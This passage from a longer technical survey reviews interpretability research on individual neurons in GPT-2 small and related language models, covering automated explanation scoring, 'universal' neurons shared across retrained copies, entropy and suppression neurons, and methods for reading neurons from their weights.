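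The pattern by layer also differed in the Llama model, where average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so later layers don't always score worse. In layers 14–18 and 30–31, the scores formed two clusters. An average would not show such a split, which is another reason to want the full set of scores for GPT-2 small.

Cost is unlikely to prevent anyone from producing automated explanations. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron in 2024. At that price, explaining all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would cost about $1,700.

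### Why an explanation scores badly

Jeff Wu, who helped lead the OpenAI project, described two kinds of failure in remarks repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. Many neurons activate on "five or six different things" with no discernible pattern, and others have a pattern that GPT-4 can't find. The simulator may also misapply a good explanation, or the neuron may follow a pattern too complicated for a short description.

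A weak explainer is the easiest cause of a low score to demonstrate, because researchers can change the description while keeping the neuron and the simulator fixed. Choi and colleagues show five descriptions of neuron 8883 in layer 31 of the Llama model. Four of them, including "technical or context-specific words," scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab," "stab" and "LAB," and scored 0.86. A researcher who had only one of the other four might have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

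The average score of the best description rose quickly over the first few samples but then leveled off, along a curve that Choi and colleagues could predict in advance. Some low scores would therefore remain no matter how many descriptions the same explainer wrote. Scores leveled off higher for better-trained explainers.

OpenAI's "neuron puzzles" test the explainer without a simulator. They are 19 artificial activation patterns with known meanings, so each has a good short description. Lee and colleagues converted GPT-4's answers and the correct ones to vectors and got an average similarity of about 0.86 out of 1. It's hard to tell how good that is, because by the same measure GPT-3.5's explanations of random GPT-2 XL neurons had a similarity of at least 0.82 to OpenAI's, and most of OpenAI's were poor. A count of correct answers would have been more useful.

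Switching the simulator to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the neurons and descriptions held fixed, lowered the average score for machine-written descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, so the choice of simulator can make a large difference. The higher score isn't necessarily fairer, though. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between descriptions and activations that a person wouldn't understand.

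Human ratings also suggest that scores can be too low. Lee and colleagues took GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and rated new explanations of them from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. GPT-4's explanations received average ratings between 4.3 and 4.4, yet explanations of such neurons scored about 0.23 on average when GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was the simulator. The simulator may not be the only cause of this gap, since people looking at a page of activations may forgive errors that lower a correlation. One Neuronpedia user complained instead that scoring could favor a wrong explanation, citing "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points."

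An experiment on layer 10 of GPT-2 XL suggests that the neurons themselves are part of the problem. OpenAI searched for weighted mixtures of the layer's neurons, called directions, that would be easier to explain. It started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to fit GPT-4's predictions, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for individual neurons in the same layer.

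The same method was used to explain and simulate both the single neurons and the directions, so its general weakness can't account for the whole gap. The gap would make sense if single neurons mixed several meanings that a better choice of direction could separate. But the search optimized the score directly, so it would have favored directions that GPT-4 can easily describe, whether or not GPT-2 XL uses them. OpenAI also got higher scores by training models with different activation functions, which again suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the network under study.

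If a neuron has several meanings, one could also give it several explanations. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o draft explanations and split them into conditions. A program then grouped similar conditions, and GPT-4o refined one description for each group in response to its score. Neurons averaged about five groups in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refining the descriptions raised their scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

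However, the groups are sometimes narrower and broader versions of one idea rather than separate meanings. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of the Llama model, one description covers the token "Rolla," a town in Missouri, another covers towns known for some institution or event, and a third covers towns of any kind. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer instead of a random sample. Their main comparison leaves out only the refinement step, so it doesn't measure how much the splitting helps.

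The hardest possibility to confirm is that a neuron has no short description. OpenAI raises this possibility, along with the possibility that a neuron represents something people have no word for. Failing to find a description can't establish either one, because a better explainer might succeed. A lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token can settle some cases. If the table predicts the neuron well and no written explanation does, the neuron follows a regular pattern that takes a long list to describe. The table can't identify a complicated pattern that depends on context, because it has only one entry per token.

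## Comparing neurons across retrained copies of the model

A low explanation score can result from the explainer, the simulator or the neuron itself. Comparing copies of the same model provides evidence without using an explainer. If retraining the model from different random weights produces a neuron with nearly the same activations, that neuron is probably not an accident of the starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues called such neurons universal and guessed that they would be easier to interpret than the rest.

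### Why a reappearing neuron might mean something

Gurnee and colleagues give two arguments for this guess. One comes from experiments on toy networks in which researchers set how much each feature mattered, and the features that mattered most got their own neurons. Stanford's copies all trained on the same text, so the same features should matter in each copy and get their own neurons.

The other argument is that a neuron that reappears in another copy is more likely to have one meaning than several, because the same combination of features is unlikely to recur by chance. Suppose training gave each neuron three of 1,000 unrelated features at random. There are about 166 million possible trios, and another copy of GPT-2 small has only 36,864 neurons, so the chance that any of them has the same trio as a given neuron is about 0.02%. If each neuron had just one feature, a match would be almost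 certain.

This depends on features being assigned to neurons close to randomly. If training tends to put features that seldom occur in the same text into one neuron, two copies could end up with the same odd combination.

### Measuring a match

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through each of the five retrained copies of GPT-2 small, which they labeled a to e, and the five of GPT-2 Medium. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, medical abstracts and computer code. They correlated the activations of each neuron in copy a with those of every neuron in each other copy, regardless of layer. For GPT-2 small, this is about 1.36 billion pairs per copy. The formula is the same as for the explanation score, with a second neuron's activations in place of the simulated ones.

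The highest of 36,864 correlations will be well above zero even if the two copies have no special neurons in common. To find out how high it would be, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of all the layer's neurons by multiplying the layer's activations by a random matrix. The mixtures contain much the same information, so if individual neurons have no special role, some mixture should match a given neuron about as well as the best real neuron does.

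For a neuron in copy a, let $r_m$ be its highest correlation with any neuron in copy $m$, and let $b_m$ be its highest correlation with any of the random mixtures made from copy $m$. Its excess correlation is the average difference over the four other copies:

$$\text{excess correlation} = \frac{(r_b - b_b) + (r_c - b_c) + (r_d - b_d) + (r_e - b_e)}{4}$$ Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

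Here is a made-up neuron from copy a:

| Other copy | Best match among neurons | Best match among random mixtures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| c | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| d | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| e | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The differences average 0.55, so the neuron counts as universal, even though the match in copy d falls short of 0.5. A neuron with best matches around 0.65 and a baseline of 0.25 would have an excess correlation of 0.40 and would not count as universal, although most people would call 0.65 a fairly strong correlation. Gurnee and colleagues say no threshold is principled.

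A neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched well in the others. For the GPT-2 Medium copy, a neuron's best and worst match scores across copies differed by an average of only 0.05, or 0.11 for universal neurons. The closest matches also tended to be at similar depths, so neurons in a given part of the model have partly similar functions in each copy.

### How many neurons reappear

In copy a of GPT-2 small, about 1,530 of 36,864 neurons (4.16%) were universal. In copy a of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 were universal (1.27%, though the paper also gives 1.23%).

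Gurnee and colleagues found the difference surprising and suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. But they also tested Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI with as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and only 1.26% of its neurons were universal, which size can't explain. Pythia-160M was trained on different text and without dropout (randomly zeroing some values during training), and it represents position differently. GPT-2 Medium's copies were trained on the same text as GPT-2 small's, also with dropout, so neither text nor dropout can explain Medium's low share. The differences may have more than one cause, or the copies of GPT-2 small may be unusual.

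None of these models is OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The 4.16% is a reasonable first guess for it, but its training text was different.

### Families of universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked at many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activations the label accounts for:

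$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the share of tokens labeled yes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Suppose a neuron's activations have a variance of 1.0 overall, 0.2 on tokens without digits, and 0.7 on the 10% of tokens with digits. The result is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.75, so whether a token contains a digit accounts for 75% of the variance.

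| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are | Source of the main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word piece | Mostly the first two layers | GPT-2 Medium copy |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that start with it | No separate figure | GPT-2 Medium copy |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as one containing a comma | Most often layers 4–6 of 24 | GPT-2 Medium copy |
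| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 | GPT-2 small copy |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread through the model | GPT-2 Medium copy |
| Semantic | Topics, places and kinds of text | No figure | GPT-2 Medium copy |

Unigram neurons were the most common. Many came in groups that respond to the same token in slightly different ways. For example, one might fire on "an" as a whole word and another on the same letters inside a longer word. Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. The semantic examples include separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and one that fires in medical abstracts.

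The test for position neurons comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024), a study of Meta's OPT models. The test measures how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, ten position neurons together covered every possible position.

Most of these families help little in interpreting the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small. Unigram and position neurons are near the start of the model. Layers 4–6 of GPT-2 Medium are at about the same relative depth as layers 2–3 of GPT-2 small. In the later layers of the GPT-2 Medium copy, almost all the universal neurons raise or lower the probability of groups of tokens, which is easier to see in their weights than in the text that activates them. That leaves syntax and semantic neurons, and semantic neurons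 are the hardest to test for automatically. Gurnee and colleagues tested for them using the Pile's labels for types of text and their own hand-labeled topics, and say this missed many interpretable neurons.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" also says that universal neurons "usually have clear interpretations," but it gives no percentage and doesn't describe reading a sample of non-universal neurons in the same way. That comparison would have made the claim much stronger, because people found themes in the top sentences for random directions in BERT.

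### What the other neurons look like

The statistical comparison includes the non-universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues computed the skew and kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activations, the values of $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b$ before GELU. Skew measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis is high when a few of them are extreme. A Gaussian (normal) distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

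The pre-activations of universal neurons had high skew and very high kurtosis, as they were usually negative and occasionally very positive. These neurons also had large weights and strongly negative biases, so they fired less often than other neurons in their layer. A neuron that detects one uncommon thing should behave this way. In an idealized case, a pre-activation that takes one value on 99% of tokens and a higher value on the other 1% has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98.

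The activations of non-universal neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. Such a neuron has no natural boundary between "on" and "off". Its top 20 passages are the far end of a smooth range, so a description of the form "fires on X" is unlikely to predict the rest of its activations. That would help explain why so many neurons get low explanation scores.

A sum of many small, unrelated influences tends to look Gaussian, so the result is what one would expect if most neurons mix many features. Voita and colleagues suggest that mixing increases with depth because later layers have to represent far more meanings than they have neurons. Early layers, in their account, deal with words and short phrases, which are few enough for some to get their own neurons. They offer this as a possible explanation for why many neurons in the first half of the OPT models never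 fired on the test text, while nearly all of those in the second half fired at least once. They haven't shown that it is the cause, and OPT uses a different activation function from GPT-2.

A Gaussian shape doesn't prove that a neuron is a mixture, though. The neuron could track one quantity that varies smoothly, such as how formal the text is. It could also have a clear response that is too rare to noticeably affect the statistics. If a neuron with otherwise Gaussian pre-activations jumps to six standard deviations above its mean on one token in 100,000, the jumps add only about 0.011 to its kurtosis. It would still jump about 1,000 times in the 100 million tokens, often enough to work out the pattern.

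### When universal neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared the five copies of GPT-2 small during training, using the checkpoints Stanford had saved at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of 400,000. They used 5 million tokens from the Pile and three thresholds for the excess correlation.

| Training step | Universal at threshold 0.4 | Universal at threshold 0.5 | Universal at threshold 0.6 |
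|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% later, with most of the increase before step 200,000. The threshold affects the share much more than the amount of training does. At step 300,000, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share from 2.41% to 11.33%.

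The 5.71% is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of copies separately and averaged the percentages. Under this method, the made-up neuron in the earlier table would count as universal for b, c and e, but not d. More neurons fall just below the threshold than just above it, so variation between pairs moves more neurons above the threshold than below it. The smaller sample of text could also affect the percentage.

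Nandan and colleagues then found that, overall, more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was consistently above 90% in layers 10 and 11 and lowest in roughly layers 2 to 5.

This fits the idea that neurons near the output settle into stable roles, since every copy has to predict the same tokens. But persistence here means only that a neuron stayed above the threshold, so a neuron at 0.52 can lose its label after a much smaller change than one at 0.80. If universal neurons in layers 3 to 5 tend to start with weaker matches, they would look less persistent even if all neurons changed by the same amount.

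### Can the model do without the rest?

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with non-universal neurons. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions considerably. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, they reported that zeroing "all non-universal neurons produces minimal change across all checkpoints and models."

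If this is literally true, most of the neurons in the retrained copies hardly matter. At step 300,000, about 94% of neurons (some 34,800) were non-universal. Removing them would delete more than 50 million of the model's 124 million parameters and leave an average of about 175 neurons per layer. If the claim holds, the model would still make nearly the same predictions. The paper doesn't mention this consequence, though it would be more remarkable than any of its other findings.

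There are good reasons to doubt it. The copies trained with weight decay, which constantly shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so tens of thousands of useless neurons should have faded away. The neurons could instead matter individually but cancel out as a group, though it's hard to see why training would maintain such an exact balance among 34,800 of them. Many neurons also sit slightly below zero on most tokens, and together they add a fairly constant vector to the residual stream that later layers depend on. Zeroing them all removes this vector too, which should make the damage worse.

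The result is open to another interpretation because the methods section doesn't say how the researchers chose the non-universal "control" neurons or mention matching their number to the universal ones. If they zeroed only a random sample of about 2,100 non-universal neurons, a small effect would be unsurprising, and the result would mean that a typical universal neuron matters more than a typical non-universal one. A mistake in the code is also possible. Rerunning the experiment while counting the zeroed neurons would settle which explanation is correct.

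A fair control sample would need to match the universal neurons in layer and weight size as well as in number. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights than their neighbors, so removing one takes more out of the residual stream. Nandan and colleagues found that removing universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in deeper layers, so the overall result may mostly reflect layer 0. It provides little evidence about whether the unexplained neurons in layers 3 to 11 are dispensable.

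### Universal and interpretable are different things

Two neurons can pass the test and still differ in important ways. For example, if two neurons have identical activations except that one also jumps to six standard deviations above its mean on one token in 100,000, their correlation is still above 0.999. An explanation of their shared behavior would be right about nearly all text but miss the extra response.

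Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons in the models, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. One neuron with larger output weights could replace several identical ones, so they suggest reasons why training might produce the extras. Weight decay favors spreading work over several neurons, and some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training. Others may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or make independent errors that average out. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which they take as support for the last two explanations.

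Rare inputs are also where retrained models disagree most. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in random seed. The models agreed more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" than on infrequent tokens and content words. This result doesn't show what any neuron does, because it concerns only predictions. But a correlation over 100 million tokens of ordinary text mostly reflects the common cases, where agreement is easiest.

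A neuron with no counterpart in other copies may still be interpretable. Suppose one copy has a neuron that fires on the names of all twelve months, while another copy has four neurons that fire on three months each. If the months are equally common, the correlation between the first neuron and any of the four is about 0.5. Subtracting the baseline puts it below the threshold, so none of the five neurons would count as matched, though each can be described in one line. A copy might also spread the months over dozens of neurons, leaving the first neuron with no match. Rare features seem especially likely to get a neuron in one copy and not in another, because giving them one reduces the training loss only slightly.

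Gurnee and colleagues hoped that the number of universal neurons would approximate the number of independently meaningful ones. Duplicates make this estimate too high and cases like the months make it too low, but nobody has measured either effect. Neuron 2478 in layer 6 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which responds to games and recreation, would be a useful case to check. Neither group compared OpenAI's model with the copies, so it isn't known whether this neuron has a counterpart in any of them.

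## Reading neurons from their weights

Catalogs, explanation scores and comparisons between copies all depend on running text through a model and recording when a neuron fires. Researchers can also study a neuron from its input and output weights alone. The output weights in the late layers are the easiest to interpret, because little processing remains before the prediction.

### From output weights to tokens

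The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into logits, has one row of 768 numbers for each token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token:

$$\text{direct effect} = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Each of the 50,257 results is the amount that one unit of activation adds to one token's logit, ignoring the final normalization.

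The made-up neuron from the first section had output weights (0.5, 0, −1, 0.2) and an activation of 1.95. Here is its effect on a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Direct effect | Change in logit at an activation of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0, −2, 1) | 2.7 | +5.3 |
| Friday | (2, 1, −1, 0) | 2.0 | +3.9 |
| the | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| blue | (1, −1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −1.0 |

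Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. This neuron multiplies the odds of "Monday" over "the" by about 130, and a reader would probably guess that it predicts days of the week. Graduate students used lists like this to label ten random neurons per layer of a GPT-2 model.

### The "an" neuron of GPT-2 large

GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, contains an unusually clear example. Researchers at a 48-hour hackathon wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an," since the choice depends on a word it hasn't produced yet. They started with GPT-2 small but couldn't find a prompt that made "an" its top prediction. GPT-2 large assigned "an" a probability of 64% on a prompt about picking an apple.

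They then changed "apple" to "lemon," which switched the prediction to "a," and set one neuron at a time to its value from the apple prompt. Restoring neuron 892 of layer 31 recovered 50% of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a." Restoring the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons in the layer had almost no net effect.

The neuron's output weights fit this result. Their product with the row for "an" is higher than with any other token's row, and the next highest products include those for "An" and versions without a leading space. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was more often the model's top prediction when the neuron was more active, and it was always the top prediction at the highest activations.

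Output weights, activations and an intervention therefore support the same short description, though the intervention used only one prompt. The description doesn't explain how earlier layers predict that a word like "apple" will follow.

Other neurons were less specific to a single token. A search for a neuron that predicts "though" found neuron 1921 of layer 28, which also predicts "however." Weights don't show how strongly a neuron usually fires, so a neuron with a weaker match to a token can still contribute more to that token's logit.

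### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Nobody can read 50,257 numbers for every neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues summarized each neuron's effects with a few statistics. They used skew and kurtosis again, this time across the vocabulary instead of across a text. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, they found three common patterns. The numbers in this table come from idealized neurons, while the examples are real:

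| Kind of neuron | Idealized effect | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance | Example in the GPT-2 Medium copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises 1% of tokens by 1 | 9.8 | 98 | 0.01 | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | Lowers 1% of tokens by 1 | −9.8 | 98 | 0.01 | Lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Raises half of the tokens by 1 and lowers the rest by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Raises tokens that start with a space and lowers the others |

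High kurtosis identifies neurons that strongly affect a few tokens, and the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Partition neurons have low kurtosis because they affect nearly every token, but their variance is high.

In all five GPT-2 Medium copies, prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the halfway point, then the pattern shifted suddenly toward suppression neurons near the very end. GPT-2's shared embedding matrix might have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. The published analysis doesn't include OpenAI's GPT-2 small. If that model follows the same pattern, its prediction neurons should become common from about layer 6, and its suppression neurons should be concentrated in the last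 layer or two.

The model seems to need both kinds for the same tokens. Several neurons in the GPT-2 Medium copy raise the probability of years and several others lower it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the suppressing neurons fire so often before years because they respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. Each neuron would make its own errors, and together they would estimate the chance of a year better than any one could. The evidence for this is a pattern in weights and activations. A more direct test would be to switch off a whole group of year neurons and check whether the model became overconfident about years.

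### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some late neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's logit. They affect the output through the final normalization, which subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. When a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, the standard deviation rises and the normalization shrinks everything else in the stream. The logits then move closer together without changing order.

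For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Doubling the standard deviation halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The top token is the same, but the prediction is less confident. Entropy measures this spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here it rises from 0.44 to 0.83. To double the standard deviation, a vector at right angles to the stream must be about 1.7 times as long as the stream, which helps explain why these "entropy neurons" have such large weights.

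Neuron 945 in layer 23 of the GPT-2 Medium copy is one of them. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in layer 22 that writes in almost the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising the layer 22 neuron's activation made predictions more confident. A retrained copy of GPT-2 small contains a pair whose directions are even closer to opposite.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about OpenAI's own GPT-2 small. It covers six neurons in layer 11: 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910.

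Stolfo and colleagues first looked for directions that have hardly any effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and measures how much the matrix stretches a vector along each one. In GPT-2 small, these stretch factors drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction, so they treated the last 12 directions as an "effective null space." The six entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space, whereas a random vector would have about 12.5% of its length there (the square root of 12/768).

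Next they tested whether the effect passes through the normalization. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, the prediction error that training reduces, then repeated this while holding the standard deviation at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect for GPT-2 small's entropy neurons, so most of their effect passes through the normalization. In Pythia and Gemma models, the share was only 30–40%.

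Neuron 2378 had the clearest role. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the second copy, the model became much more confident and neuron 2378 became more active. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. With six-token phrases repeated in natural text, the entropy fell by up to 20%.

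This hedging slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. The same neuron fires in a text about skin treatments, where the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes."

Neuron 2870 also lowers confidence, but it fires strongly only at the start of long repetitions. After "Mr. Smith," for instance, a second "Mr." might introduce someone else.

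Neuron 2378's activation depends partly on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repeated text, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition, whatever the text is.

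The study also introduced the concept of token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. A model's low-confidence predictions tend to resemble overall token frequencies, so these neurons can also change its confidence. Most of the evidence comes from the last layer of Pythia 410M, where neuron 417 suppresses common tokens. This moves predictions closer to overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

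Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 small too, and for some of them about 60% of the effect passed through token frequency. They don't give a count. These neurons may matter less in this model, because the entropy neurons moved its predictions toward or away from token frequencies much more than they did. Stolfo and colleagues also estimated the frequencies from OpenWebText, not from GPT-2's own training text.

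The six entropy neurons are selected examples from a layer of 3,072, so they don't show how much of layer 11 controls confidence. Such neurons may also be easier to find in GPT-2 because it was trained with dropout. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout and one without. In the version with dropout, the unembedding matrix mapped about ten directions much closer to zero.

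### Neurons that switch attention heads off

A neuron can also affect attention heads in later layers. A head's attention across the available tokens adds up to 100%, and heads often put nearly all of it on the first token of the text. In the GPT-2 Medium copy, the vector that a typical head takes from that token is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. If a neuron raises a head's attention to the first token from 50% to 90%, the share left for other tokens falls from 50% to 10%, and the head's output shrinks to roughly a fifth of its size.

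To find neurons that cause this, Gurnee and colleagues used a score calculated entirely from weights:

$$h = w_{\text{out}} \cdot (W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{first}})$$

Here $k_{\text{first}}$ is the vector a head uses to decide how much attention the first token gets, and $W_Q$ is the matrix that turns the current token's stream into the head's query. A positive score means the neuron should push the head's attention toward the first token, and a negative score means it should push attention away.

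Neuron 3594 had the highest score in layer 4 for one of the heads in layer 5. When the researchers removed its contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew, as the score predicted. They give five more examples, including three neurons in layer 14 that all act on one head in layer 15.

These results show that a middle-layer neuron's weights can reveal what it does even if it has no clear effect on the vocabulary. All the examples come from the GPT-2 Medium copy, but the same scores would be easy to calculate for GPT-2 small.

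### Why the middle layers are harder

Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer because its neurons have a direct path to the final normalization and the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, five more layers, with 60 attention heads and 15,360 MLP neurons, process a layer 6 neuron's output before it gets there. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix measures only the effect of the part that stays in the residual stream unchanged. The neuron may mainly trigger other neurons or redirect attention, in which case the top tokens would not show its main effect.

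A later neuron can also erase what an earlier one wrote. For example, a neuron might have input weights that form a vector of length 1 and output weights that form the opposite vector. If the residual stream has a component of 3 in the input direction, the neuron fires at about 3 and adds about −3 in that direction, leaving almost nothing there (ignoring the bias and normalization). If the output weights equaled the input weights, the component would grow to about 6 instead.

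Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found both kinds in a GPT-2 model and in the larger GPT-J, and called them erasure and preserve neurons. He compared every neuron's output weights with the input weights of neurons in the same layer and the next layer, and the closest matches were much stronger within the same layer.

The retrained copy of GPT-2 small also has neurons like this. Almost all of its most frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons mostly in the first quarter of the model. The weights suggest that such a neuron removes a direction from the residual stream, but they don't show what that direction means.

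In principle, one could trace a middle-layer neuron forward by comparing its output weights with the input weights of every later neuron. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, there are about 47 million pairs to compare. A close match shows only that one neuron could affect the other. The actual effect depends on how strongly the first neuron fires and on what else is in the residual stream, because the later neuron's GELU may pass the signal or block it.

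Every neuron has a list of top tokens, even if its weights are random. A list with no theme doesn't show that a neuron does nothing, and a vague theme is weak evidence that the neuron affects those tokens in practice. High kurtosis makes a theme more believable because it shows that the top tokens stand out from the rest.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into parts

A neuron with several meanings may have low kurtosis because its weights mix several groups of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE to separate them. It starts with a neuron's weight vector $w$ and searches for a rotated version $v$ that minimizes

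$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + \big(1 - \cos(w, v)\big)$$

Here Kurt is the kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. The first term favors directions that strongly affect a small group of tokens, the second penalizes directions far from the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions vocabulary channels.

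They had some evidence that kurtosis is a useful signal. Earlier work had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote a single concept. The typical neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

The main tests used Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. An AI model described each channel, and another prompt was used to generate texts that fit the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fit. The channels came from the neurons' input weights, so the test checked descriptions of what makes a neuron fire.

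| Model and layer | Channels that passed (ROTATE) | Best result from sparse autoencoder features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

Avrahamy and colleagues report that the method works best in the middle and late layers. In the Llama model, the pass rate was higher in layers 18 and 22 than in layers 4 and 8, where it was about half. In Gemma, it stayed between 43% and 47% in all five layers tested, from layer 2 to layer 24, so the advantage may not hold across models.

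In a sample of Gemma neurons, the median rank of a channel's top tokens in the neuron's original list was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to what randomly chosen tokens would give. This makes the behavioral tests especially important, because the search could have found groups of tokens that have little to do with the neuron. If it had, the channels would be unlikely to pass those tests so much more often than the baseline. Running the search again from different random starts also gave very similar channels.

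The channels were also useful for describing whole neurons. On passages ranked 100th to 500th in activation, an AI judge preferred descriptions built from channels to those by Choi and colleagues in 63–69% of comparisons.

Nobody appears to have published results from this method for GPT-2 small, though it should also work on GPT-2's simpler kind of neuron. It would probably miss entropy and position neurons, because it detects only patterns in the vocabulary.

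### Reading what makes a neuron fire

Input weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where the input is still close to raw text. But in GPT-2 small, first-layer neurons also receive the output of 12 attention heads, which mix in information from earlier tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) presents a way to account for six of those heads.

The attention that a head pays to the token at position $i$ is approximately

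$$\text{attention}_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i \times \text{content}_i}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \times \text{content}_j}$$

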